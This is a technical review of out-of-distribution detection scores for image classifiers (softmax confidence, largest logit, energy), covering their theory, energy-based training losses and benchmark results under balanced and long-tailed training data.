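In the SVHN example, the largest logit separated the two images as well as the energy did. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the largest logit by itself as a score. They were concerned with classifiers that have hundreds of classes, many of which look alike. Such a classifier may divide its probability among several similar breeds of dog, so an ordinary dog gets a low MSP even though its largest logit can still be high.

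On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, replacing the MSP with the largest logit barely changed the average AUROC, from 90.08% to 90.22%. For a network trained on the 365 scene categories of Places365, the average rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of that increase came from artificial images, such as computer-generated blobs, for which the AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. For photographs of scenes from other categories, it rose only from 61% to 64%.

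The identity can be rearranged to show what separates the two scores:

$$-E(x) = z_m - \log \text{MSP}$$

The energy score adds a bonus for low confidence to the largest logit. At an MSP of 0.99 the bonus is 0.01, and at 0.5 it is 0.69. A network that is nearly always confident therefore gives almost the same ranking with both. Zhang and colleagues later tested all three scores on the same networks, with these AUROCs:

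| Training set | OOD group | MSP | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0% | 87.5% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7% | 91.1% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.3% | 82.9% | 82.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.1% | 91.1% | 90.9% |
| ImageNet-1K | near | 76.0% | 76.5% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 85.2% | 89.6% | 89.5% |

The energy score is better than the MSP on far-OOD images but not on near-OOD images, and it barely differs from the largest logit in any comparison. On CIFAR-10, its differences from the MSP are about as large as the variation between training runs. Its clearest gain over the MSP is four points on far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, but this was measured on a single network.

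Whether the other logits help depends on the network. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* observes that OOD inputs tend to have a lower largest logit but higher values for the remaining classes. If so, the energy score counts the remaining logits in the wrong direction, since they should lower the score. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, describe the three scores in these terms. The energy score gives the other logits a positive sign, the MSP gives them a negative sign, and the maximum-logit score leaves them out. They compared the scores on six ImageNet networks, and each score had the lowest FPR95 on at least one of these three:

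| Network | MSP | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.8% | 80.3% | 86.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.0% | 66.4% | 64.3% |
| Swin Transformer | 54.2% | 47.9% | 48.7% |

Averaged over all six networks, the largest logit had the lowest FPR95, at 54.5%, followed by the energy score at 56.4% and the MSP at 58.3%. The MSP had the highest average AUROC, at 82.1%, and the energy score had the lowest, at 80.7%. The energy score's large advantage in 2020 therefore does not hold in general. Newer detectors still use the energy score as a component. *TriScore* (2026), for example, combines a version of it with two other signals.

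All three scores also share a limitation. The final layer passes on only the aspects of the features that affect some class's logit, and *CORE* (2026) points out that any score computed from the logits will miss an unfamiliar image whose logits are confident. For example, if a pickup truck produces a high "truck" logit in a CIFAR-10 network, all three scores will treat it as familiar.

### Energy as a training loss

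Liu and colleagues also proposed a second use of the energy, which requires extra outlier images and changes the network. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on images of plant diseases, includes both uses. The network continues training on the usual cross-entropy loss plus 0.1 times an energy loss:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \underset{\text{ID}}{\text{mean}}\, \max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2 + \underset{\text{outliers}}{\text{mean}}\, \max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2$$

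The first term penalises ID images whose energy is above the margin $m_{\text{in}}$, and the second penalises outliers whose energy is below the margin $m_{\text{out}}$. Images on the right side of their margin add nothing to the loss. The formula uses the energy itself, so both margins are negative.

The paper's main text appears to swap the candidate values for the two margins. It lists −3, −5 and −7 for $m_{\text{in}}$ and values from −15 to −27 for $m_{\text{out}}$. The appendix gives the best settings for CIFAR-10 as $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$, and only this order makes sense. With these margins, an ID image and an outlier with the energies from the earlier example, −11.19 and −7.11, have penalties of 11.81² = 139 and 2.11² = 4.5, so training lowers the first energy towards −23 and raises the second towards −5. With the margins reversed, both penalties are zero and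 the loss does nothing to separate the two images. Wu and colleagues use the same order in a similar loss, with margins of −25 for ID images and −7 for their substitute outliers.

The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection scraped from the web, after the removal of all CIFAR images. Ten further passes through the training data gave these averages over the same six OOD sets:

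| Training set | Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | energy score, no fine-tuning | 33.01% | 91.88% | 5.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | outlier exposure | 8.53% | 98.30% | 5.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | energy loss | 3.32% | 98.92% | 4.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | energy score, no fine-tuning | 73.60% | 79.56% | 24.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | outlier exposure | 58.10% | 85.19% | 24.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | energy loss | 47.55% | 88.46% | 24.58% |

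Fine-tuning with either outlier exposure or the energy loss improves detection far more than replacing the MSP with the energy score does, while barely reducing accuracy. The energy loss outperforms outlier exposure on both training sets, which were balanced. Outlier exposure makes the probabilities for outliers nearly uniform, which constrains only the differences between their logits. The energy loss also sets the logits' overall level. But the comparison changes the loss and the detection score together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned each network only once, with a fixed random seed.

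Wu and colleagues objected to the fixed margins on theoretical grounds. Turning energies into probabilities for whole images requires a normalising constant $Z$, a sum over all possible images. For a finished network, $Z$ is the same for every input and doesn't affect the ranking. During fine-tuning $Z$ changes, so lowering an image's energy does not necessarily make the image more probable under the model. They replaced the two margins with a loss based on the difference in energy between pairs of images, in which $Z$ cancels. Their outliers were altered training images, such as rotated or blurred ones. Compared with the margins, the new loss raised average AUROC from 83.3% to 88.0% on CIFAR-100, but only from 96.2% to 96.3% on CIFAR-10.

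## Why do these scores work when the classes are balanced?

Liu and colleagues explain the energy score in terms of density. The density $p(x)$ measures how common inputs like $x$ are in the distribution behind the training data, so a detector that knew it could flag inputs with a low density. Treating a classifier as an energy-based model gives a density over images:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad \log p(x) = -E(x) - \log Z$$

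The normalising constant $Z$ doesn't affect how inputs are ranked, so Wu and colleagues use the energy in place of $-\log p(x)$. However, $p(x)$ here is the density defined by the network's own energies, and it matches the real density only if training makes it do so.

### What training does to the energy

Liu and colleagues argue from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. For an image with correct class $y$ and a network with weights $\theta$,

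$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = -(1-p_y)\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial \theta} + \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial \theta}$$

Training moves the weights against this gradient. This raises the correct logit, with a stronger push the further $p_y$ is from 1, and lowers every other logit in proportion to its probability. Liu and colleagues argue that the rise affects the energy more than the falls do, because the correct logit dominates the sum of exponentials, so training lowers the energy of ID inputs overall.

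A short calculation supports them for images the network already gets right. If a small step of size $\eta$ could move each logit independently, the negative energy would change by about

$$\eta\left(p_y - \sum_k p_k^2\right)$$

This is never negative when $y$ is the predicted class. For the cat picture, with probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, it is 0.10η. If the picture were labeled "dog", it would be −0.65η, so the step would raise the energy.

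This calculation doesn't show what happens to the energy of mushrooms. The network uses the same weights for all images, so a step that lowers the energy of cats may lower the energy of mushrooms just as much. Training the network to model density would need a term for $\log Z$, which penalises low energy everywhere else. Grathwohl and colleagues train their classifier to model the inputs as well as the labels. Liu and colleagues avoid this because estimating densities over all possible images can be intractable and unstable.

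### The objection

Grathwohl and colleagues also identified the main weakness of the density argument. Adding the same number to all the logits of an image changes $\log p(x)$ but does not change the classifier's output or the loss. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) points out that this number can differ from image to image, so it can be any function $c(x)$.

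The choice of $c(x)$ can make the energy score useless. Setting $c(x) = E(x)$ turns each logit into the logarithm of its class probability. The probabilities still add up to 1, so the negative energy is zero for every image and the AUROC is 50%. The accuracy, the loss and the MSP do not change. Subtracting 10 from the logits of cat pictures only would lower the cat picture's negative energy from 4.14 to −5.86, below the mushroom's 2.03.

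Bayes' rule shows what the density argument needs. Suppose the network's probabilities are exactly right, and write $\pi_y$ for the class prior. Then

$$p_y = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,\pi_y}{p(x)}$$

Since $z_y = \log p_y - E(x)$, each logit has three parts:

$$z_y = \log p(x \mid y) + \log \pi_y + c(x), \qquad c(x) = -E(x) - \log p(x)$$

With balanced classes, $\log \pi_y$ is the same for all of them and doesn't affect any ranking. (With unequal priors, it favours the head classes.) Rearranging the second equation gives

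$$-E(x) = \log p(x) + c(x)$$

The energy score ranks inputs by density only if this sum always increases with $p(x)$. A constant $c(x)$ would be enough, but it isn't necessary. If $p(x)$ is 150 times as high for a familiar image as for an unfamiliar one, their log densities differ by about 5, so the score ranks the pair correctly as long as $c(x)$ is less than about 5 higher for the unfamiliar image. The cross-entropy loss doesn't limit how much $c(x)$ can differ between the two images.

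Even a score that matched the density perfectly might not detect OOD inputs reliably. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that densities from deep generative models are unreliable for OOD detection. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, cite findings that such models can assign OOD inputs a higher likelihood than ID inputs.

### Is the level really arbitrary?

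The best reply to the objection is that $c(x)$ can't be an arbitrary function in a real network. The logits come from a final layer, where the gradient for the weights $w_k$ of class $k$ is the feature vector $h$ multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_k$. Since these derivatives add up to zero across the classes, ordinary gradient descent doesn't change the sum of the classes' weight vectors, and weight decay shrinks that sum towards zero. The average logit $\bar z$ is this sum multiplied by the features and divided by the number of classes, plus a constant, so it should vary little between images. This holds only approximately for optimisers that rescale the step for each weight separately.

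A nearly constant average rules out the examples above, but it also changes what the energy score measures. Averaging $\log p_k = z_k + E(x)$ over the $K$ classes gives

$$-E(x) = \bar z - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k$$

For the cat picture, this is 2 + 2.14 = 4.14. If $\bar z$ is the same for every image, the ranking depends only on the class probabilities, and the score is high when they are far from uniform. If one image is a thousand times less likely than another under every class, both have the same class probabilities and therefore the same energy score. So the reply explains why the score is not arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the score tracks density. An unfamiliar image gets a low score only if it makes the known classes harder to tell apart, which is also what the MSP relies on.

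*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that ID and OOD inputs often have similar average logits, which fits this account. But the support is weak because the measurements come from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's logits measure how similar an image is to each class name and don't come from a final layer trained on those classes.

Training with outliers removes the ambiguity altogether. The energy loss with margins $m_{\text{in}}$ and $m_{\text{out}}$ depends on the level of the logits. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that its ideal solution satisfies

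$$-E(x) = p(\text{in} \mid x)\,(m_{\text{out}} - m_{\text{in}}) - m_{\text{out}}$$

where $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ came from the ID set rather than the outlier set. With the margins of −23 and −5 used for CIFAR-10, the negative energy would run from 5 for a certain outlier to 23 for a certain ID image. The score then does the same job as a classifier trained to separate the two sets. This result doesn't apply to the energy score of an ordinary network.

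### Familiar features

If density doesn't explain why the scores work on ordinary networks, the features have to. Ignoring constants, the gap between the predicted class $m$ and another class $j$ is

$$z_m - z_j = (w_m - w_j)\cdot h = \lVert w_m - w_j \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the features and the difference of the two weight vectors. Long feature vectors that point in a direction typical of a known class produce wide gaps. Wide gaps raise the MSP, and they raise the negative energy too if the average logit stays put.

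Like Pearce and colleagues, Dietterich and Guyer attribute low scores to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones (*The Familiarity Hypothesis*, 2022). They found that in a network trained on six of the CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes activated an average of about ten features above a value of 1, compared with six for images of the other four classes.

To check that the missing features describe the object and not the background, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, then blurred the object in each image and recorded which features changed. The most important features were those that weakened when the object was blurred and counted in favour of its class. On the OOD image with the lowest top logit, these features contributed 6.2 less to the logit than on an average image of the predicted class. The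 next largest shortfall, 1.1, came from features that strengthen when the object is blurred and count against the class.

Across all 857 OOD images, the first group of features accounted for nearly all the variation in the largest logit. It also explained the failures, because the OOD images with the highest logits activated these features even more than the average known image did. One would expect this of cats, one of the unknown classes, if they share enough features with dogs.

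### Longer feature vectors

Several groups have found that known images have longer feature vectors than unknown ones. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports a related pattern, in which the features of OOD images cluster around a single point and an image's distance from that point indicates how familiar it is. One of its examples uses faces as ID images and ImageNet photographs as OOD.

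An early explanation was that cross-entropy training rewards long feature vectors because they widen the gaps between logits. *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Chai and colleagues, 2023) shows that this explanation is incomplete. With weight decay, the network's feature vectors got shorter during training, yet the difference between ID and OOD images remained.

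Park and colleagues interpret the length of a layer's feature vector as the confidence of a hidden classifier. This classifier replaces each weight connecting the features to the class logits with +1 or −1, according to its sign. For example, if an image has features of 3, 0 and 1, and the signs for its class are +, − and +, the hidden logit is 3 − 0 + 1 = 4. This equals the sum of the features' absolute values, which is one measure of length. A class with the signs −, + and + gets only −3 + 0 + 1 = −2. Park and colleagues prove that the length equals the largest hidden logit when the signs for the correct class match the pattern of active features, and that training encourages this match. However, the theorem assumes that OOD images produce low hidden confidence and doesn't explain why.

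Their experiments say more about the cause. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with different kinds of labels and used the feature length to separate these images from OOD images:

| Labels | Separates training images from OOD | Works equally well on new ID images |
|---|---|---|
| The ten object classes | yes | yes |
| One class per image, with altered copies | yes | yes |
| One class per image, no copies | yes | no |
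| Two classes assigned at random | yes | no |
| The same class for every image | no | – |

The feature length becomes useful only after the network learns to tell some classes apart. The images within each class also need something in common for this to carry over to new images. Balanced training on real classes meets both conditions.

There are exceptions to this pattern, so length alone is not a dependable sign of familiarity. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) notes that unrecognisable or deliberately altered images can activate a network's features strongly. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that even ordinary photographs from NINCO, an OOD test set for ImageNet, tend to have longer feature vectors than ImageNet's own images. A long vector produces wide gaps only if it points in a direction the final layer uses.

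### The gap between the logits

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests the gaps directly. Its score, LogitGap, is the average difference between the largest logit and the others, the quantity that also determines the MSP's ranking at very high temperatures. In the CLIP tests below, it uses only the top fifth of the logits, because the lowest ones are much the same for ID and OOD images. The table gives average AUROCs, with the MSP, largest logit and energy computed on the same networks:

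| ID data and network | MSP | Largest logit | Energy | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 89.8% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| ImageNet-100, CLIP | 90.4% | 90.1% | 89.1% | 91.4% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 77.2% | 77.0% | 74.8% | 79.2% |

Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change LogitGap, so it can't benefit from their overall level. It still does better than the energy score in all three rows, although by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the level carries valuable information about density, and most of the useful information seems to be in the gaps between logits.

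### What neither score can detect

Both scores use only the logits, so they miss any change in the features that leaves the logits alone. Take a network with two features and two classes, cat and dog. The first feature has a weight of 1 for cat and −1 for dog. The second responds to the gills of a mushroom, and since neither class has gills, its weight is 0 for both. A cat might have features of 2 and 0, and a mushroom with a vaguely cat-like outline might have 2 and 5. The first two rows of the table show that both scores are identical for the two images:

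| Weights of second feature | Features | Logits | MSP | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 2, 0 | 2, −2 | 0.982 | 2.02 |
| 0 and 0 | 2, 5 | 2, −2 | 0.982 | 2.02 |
| 1 and 1 | 2, 0 | 2, −2 | 0.982 | 2.02 |
| 1 and 1 | 2, 5 | 7, 3 | 0.982 | 7.02 |

In the last two rows, the second feature has a weight of 1 for both classes, so it raises both logits equally. The gills still don't affect the MSP, but they shift the energy score in the wrong direction, making the mushroom appear more familiar than the cat. Such weights should be rare after training with weight decay, since the weights for each feature then add up to nearly zero across the classes. In practice, the two scores should therefore miss almost the same inputs.

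Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024), in *FEVER-OOD*, describe the blind spot in general terms. If $W$ is the matrix of the final layer's weights and $\delta$ is a change in the features with $W\delta = 0$, then

$$W(h + \delta) = Wh$$

and all the logits stay the same. The changes with this property form the null space of $W$. Its dimension is the number of features minus the rank of $W$, and the rank can't exceed the number of classes. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so with ten classes at least 502 of the 512 independent directions are invisible to both scores.

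Changes in some other directions barely affect the energy. A change of length $d$ orthogonal to the null space moves the logit vector by at least $d\,\sigma_{\min}$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero singular value of $W$. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.01, a change of length 10 may move the logit vector by only 0.1, and the energy then changes by at most 0.1.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues tried to shrink the blind spot by inserting a narrower linear layer before the final one and penalising small singular values. On ImageNet-100, in a network already trained with artificial outliers, this lowered the average FPR95 from 40% to about 36% and raised the AUROC from 91.6% to 93.1%. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to a single one, whose rank here is no higher than before, so the inserted layer can't recover more information from the original features. The benefit must come from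 what the rest of the network learns when trained this way.

The blind spot matters only if the invisible directions distinguish known from unknown images. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, argue that they often do. Small weights help separate the known classes by suppressing irrelevant features, but those features may be the ones that mark an image as unknown. Their detector combines the features before and after weighting, and removing either set made it worse. Other detectors that read the features directly can also use this information. Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, derive the same blind spot for the energy and the MSP but stress that it doesn't make either score weak. Both can do well when the logits contain evidence that an image is unfamiliar.

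A network's features leave out some information about its inputs. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, then tested it on dogs. Training did not require the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped heavily. A detector based on distances between features reached an AUROC of only 53.7%. Logits are computed from the features, so scores based on them have the same problem. Li and colleagues conclude that such scores measure uncertainty about which known class fits best, rather than whether any of them fits.

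### Recent comparisons on ordinary data

The scores nonetheless work well enough on many balanced datasets that Li and colleagues call the MSP highly competitive. Which of them works better depends on the network. *TriScore* compares them on four networks trained on ImageNet, using the OpenOOD framework. These AUROCs give equal weight to near-OOD and far-OOD images:

| Network | MSP | Largest logit | Energy |
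|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 83.0% | 82.7% |
| RegNet | 87.1% | 91.9% | 92.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.8% | 75.9% | 70.7% |
| Swin-T | 81.5% | 80.2% | 77.3% |
| Average | 82.3% | 82.8% | 80.7% |

The energy score does better on the two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and RegNet, while the MSP does better on the two transformers, by as much as nine points on ViT-B/16. Shijo and colleagues' FPR95 results for a ResNet and a Swin Transformer show the opposite pattern, so differences in training or in the test images may matter more than the type of network. *TriScore* suggests that some classes have persistently higher logits for reasons unrelated to the image, which would distort the energy score. It therefore subtracts each class's average logit before computing the score.

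Good accuracy on the known classes doesn't guarantee that either score works. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to sort apple leaves into healthy ones and four diseases. The training set is mildly imbalanced, with about four times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest. The network averaged 93.4% accuracy across the classes, yet its AUROCs were poor:

| OOD images | MSP | Energy |
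|---|---|---|
| Cars | 48.2% | 51.6% |
| Textures | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Flowers | 41.5% | 40.4% |

The author expected cars to be the easiest to detect because they look nothing like leaves, but both scores did about as well as chance on them. Both scores did worse than chance on flowers, so flowers tended to be rated more like known leaves than the actual leaves were.

Changing the loss helped considerably, even without outlier images. One version replaced the softmax with five independent yes-or-no outputs, one per class, and used the highest probability as the score. The AUROC rose to 75.1% for cars, 84.4% for textures and 79.4% for flowers, and accuracy rose slightly to 94.2%. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* attributes the gains to removing competition between the classes, since all five outputs can be low at once. The new loss also changes when the same number is added to every logit, so training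 does determine their overall level. But the new loss may have changed the features as well, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

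## How far do the scores decline when the training data are long-tailed?

The apple-leaf training set had an imbalance ratio of about four. The standard long-tailed benchmarks use 100 or more, and there both scores get much worse. Wang and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR10-LT at ratio 100, then tested both on the same balanced ID images and the same six OOD sets. They did the same for several methods that train with outlier images. These are averages over the six sets:

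| Method | AUROC, balanced | AUROC, long-tailed | FPR95, balanced | FPR95, long-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary training | 85.86% | 72.28% | 52.52% | 66.07% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.68% | 89.92% | 14.59% | 34.80% |
| Energy loss with outliers | 96.59% | 89.31% | 14.80% | 40.88% |

FPR95 here is the share of ID images that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD images. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images are OOD. To catch nine or ten of them, the MSP raises about 520 false alarms with the balanced network and about 650 with the long-tailed one. *VMF-GOS* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still defines FPR95 this way and reuses the long-tailed MSP results as a baseline.

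The MSP loses the most AUROC points, but the energy loss has the larger proportional increase in wrongly ordered ID–OOD pairs. The share of such pairs, which is 100% minus the AUROC, doubles for the MSP, from 14% to 28%, and triples for the energy loss, from 3.4% to 10.7%. Three other methods that train with outliers lose between 4 and 9 AUROC points.

The last row of the table shows how well the energy loss works under imbalanced training. It is easy to mistake for a result on the energy score of an ordinary classifier, which the table leaves out.

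### Both scores on ordinary classifiers

That comparison comes from Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They were developing a training loss of their own, but they also computed the MSP and the energy score on ResNet-18 networks before any training with outliers:

| Training set | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | Accuracy |
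|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.25% | 91.55% | 31.32% | 29.07% | 93.69% |
| CIFAR10-LT | 74.55% | 80.33% | 61.30% | 53.82% | 73.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.14% | 79.78% | 62.78% | 57.59% | 75.70% |
| CIFAR100-LT | 61.17% | 64.08% | 83.30% | 80.59% | 40.22% |

The AUROCs fall by 11 to 16 points. The losses are more serious on CIFAR-100, where the scores were already closer to chance. There, the MSP drops from 26 points above chance to 11, and the energy score from 30 to 14. When Choi and colleagues repeated the long-tailed measurements with a wide residual network, each of the four AUROCs changed by less than one point.

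The MSP results from Choi and colleagues also provide a check on those of Wang and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC falls by similar amounts, 14.7 points in one study and 13.6 in the other, but the FPR95 rises by 30 points in one and 14 in the other. Most of this difference comes from the balanced networks, whose FPR95 is 31.3% in one study and 52.5% in the other. The long-tailed networks differ by less than five points. Both groups used a ResNet-18 and the SC-OOD sets, and they presumably follow the same FPR95 convention, since Choi and colleagues list their values next to those from the earlier study. The training recipe for the balanced network may explain the gap. The AUROC gives a steadier estimate of the decline here than the FPR95 does.

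Other measurements on long-tailed networks are similarly low, but they lack a matching balanced network for comparison. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) trained a ResNet-32 on a long-tailed CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of only 50. The MSP's AUROC averaged 59.9% over five OOD sets, reaching 73.5% on LSUN but no more than about 60% on any of the others.

Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 53.8% for the MSP on ImageNet-LT with a ResNet-50. Even when the detector only had to catch 80% of the OOD images, it flagged 73% of the ID images, compared with 80% for random guessing.

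### The smaller training set

None of these before-and-after comparisons isolates the effect of imbalance, because making a dataset long-tailed also makes it smaller. CIFAR10-LT has a quarter as many images as CIFAR-10, and CIFAR100-LT has about a fifth as many as CIFAR-100. A network trained on a quarter of the images would probably make more mistakes and separate OOD images less well even if the classes were equally common. With the same number of passes through its training set, it would also take only a quarter as many training steps.

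A fairer control for CIFAR10-LT would be a balanced set of the same size, with about 1,240 images per class. CIFAR10-LT has more images than that for airplanes, automobiles and birds, and fewer for the other seven classes, down to 50 for trucks. Any remaining difference between networks trained on the two sets would come from how the images are divided among the classes.

In *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) controlled for the number of training images. They drew imbalanced subsets of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a balanced subset with the same number of images, then trained a network on each. The OOD images came from iNaturalist (photographs of living things), SUN, Places and Textures. The softmax and energy scores both did considerably worse after imbalanced training, as did the two other post-hoc detectors in the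 comparison. This is the best evidence that the decline isn't due only to having fewer images.

The decline that remains after correcting for dataset size is harder to determine, because Jiang and colleagues show the balanced results as bar charts without printed values. They do give numbers for a network trained on the full, balanced ImageNet, where the energy score had an AUROC of 89.0% and an FPR95 of 48.8%. Training on their most imbalanced subset gave 59.9% and 95.3% on the same four OOD sets. The 29-point drop in AUROC can't be attributed entirely to imbalance, because the full dataset also has far more images and the networks may differ.

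These are the AUROCs for the most imbalanced subset, on two networks:

| OOD set | ResNet-101, MSP | ResNet-101, energy | MobileNet, MSP | MobileNet, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 63.95% | 55.99% | 63.47% | 63.42% |
| SUN | 66.60% | 71.12% | 67.27% | 74.95% |
| Places | 66.84% | 70.24% | 64.16% | 70.30% |
| Textures | 42.74% | 42.38% | 59.88% | 70.69% |
| Average | 60.03% | 59.93% | 63.69% | 69.84% |

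Jiang and colleagues use the other convention for FPR95, which counts the OOD images accepted. On the ResNet-101, the average FPR95 was 95.4% for the MSP and 95.3% for the energy score. A detector that accepted 95% of images at random would also score 95%, so neither score did better than chance at this threshold. The results were somewhat better on MobileNet, at 89.2% for the MSP and 86.4% for the energy score.

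The AUROCs of about 42% for Textures are worse than chance, so textures tended to score higher than photographs of the known classes.

### Degrees of imbalance

Jiang and colleagues also varied the imbalance. Their class sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which the sizes fall in proportion to $x^{-(a+1)}$, so a larger tail index $a$ makes the curve steeper. These are the ResNet-101 averages over the four OOD sets:

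| Tail index | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.44% | 62.12% | 87.95% | 89.65% |
| 3 | 66.83% | 64.62% | 88.37% | 89.72% |
| 4 | 66.44% | 63.55% | 89.16% | 91.44% |
| 5 | 65.89% | 64.68% | 90.36% | 91.26% |
| 6 | 64.65% | 63.63% | 90.50% | 92.20% |
| 7 | 61.49% | 60.47% | 94.23% | 94.85% |
| 8 | 60.03% | 59.93% | 95.44% | 95.30% |

The MSP's AUROC barely changes up to a tail index of 5, then falls by almost six points. Its FPR95 worsens with each increase in the index. The energy score changes less regularly, and its AUROC is highest at an index of 5. Both scores already perform poorly at an index of 2, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that even slight imbalance can harm a detector. However, this series isolates the effect of imbalance less well than the equal-size comparison. If the largest class keeps its size, a steeper curve leaves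 fewer images in total, so the trend may partly reflect training set size.

GradNorm, a post-hoc score based on the size of the gradients an image produces in the network, showed no downward trend on the networks where the MSP and the energy score declined. Its average AUROC was between 68.5% and 72.1% at every level of imbalance. This suggests that the networks hadn't lost all the information relevant to detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

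Each row of the table comes from a single random draw. To test how much the draw matters, Jiang and colleagues drew ten datasets with an index of 2 and ten with an index of 8, with different classes becoming rare each time. As the index rose from 2 to 8, the MSP's AUROC, averaged over the draws and the four OOD sets, fell from 64.0% to 59.5%. The energy score's AUROC fell about twice as far, from 62.6% to 53.8%, and its FPR95 rose from 90.4% to 97.3%. The draw in the table therefore favoured the energy score, and the near tie between the two scores at an index of 8 is misleading.

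### Does the energy score keep its advantage?

The energy score keeps its lead over the MSP when the CIFAR training sets are long-tailed. Choi and colleagues found that its lead in AUROC was 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.8 on CIFAR10-LT, while on CIFAR-100 it was 3.6 points and on CIFAR100-LT slightly smaller, at 2.9. The energy score also led on near-OOD images. With a ResNet-50 trained on an imbalanced CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images as OOD, Jiang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 83.6% for the energy score and 81.8% for the MSP. With the two datasets swapped, the figures were 70.9% and 68.5%.

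The lead is larger on CIFAR10-LT, possibly because the energy score, unlike the MSP, doesn't penalise a truck that the network partly confuses with an automobile.

Whether the energy score beats the MSP on the imbalanced ImageNet subsets depends on the network and the OOD set. The energy score does worse than the MSP on the ResNet-101, better by one point on a ResNet-50 (61.0% against 59.9%) and better by six points on MobileNet. These differences between networks may not be due to imbalance, since the FPR95 results of Shijo and colleagues differ in the same way between a MobileNet and a ResNet trained on ordinary ImageNet. On the ResNet-101, the energy score does better than the MSP on SUN at every tail index but much worse on iNaturalist.

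A broader comparison comes from Peng, Chen and Gu, who computed both scores on the same 22 frozen networks, 11 for each long-tailed CIFAR set. Most were trained with methods designed for long-tailed OOD detection, including PASCL, PATT and DARL. Another used cross-entropy with a log-prior adjustment, which adds the logarithm of each class prior to the logits during training to offset the advantage of common classes. This is a selection of their AUROCs:

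| Training method | CIFAR10-LT, MSP | CIFAR10-LT, energy | CIFAR100-LT, MSP | CIFAR100-LT, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-prior adjustment | 81.32% | 85.06% | 67.96% | 73.44% |
| PASCL, no outliers | 83.53% | 87.08% | 70.74% | 76.20% |
| PATT, no outliers | 87.47% | 90.17% | 79.75% | 80.29% |
| PATT, with outliers | 86.25% | 81.78% | 78.73% | 73.86% |
| DARL | 83.78% | 77.20% | 68.54% | 62.17% |

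The energy score had the higher AUROC on 7 of the 11 networks for CIFAR10-LT and on 9 of the 11 for CIFAR100-LT. Among the networks trained without real outlier images, DARL, which creates artificial outliers by mixing training images, was the only exception on either dataset. Training with outliers did not consistently favour the MSP. Three of the four CIFAR100-LT networks trained with real outliers had a higher AUROC with the energy score, although PATT's order reversed in favour of the MSP when it was trained with them.

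AUROC and FPR95 again give different results in places. With the log-prior adjustment on CIFAR10-LT, the energy score's AUROC is almost four points higher than the MSP's, but their FPR95 is nearly the same, at 50.5% for the energy score and 50.6% for the MSP.

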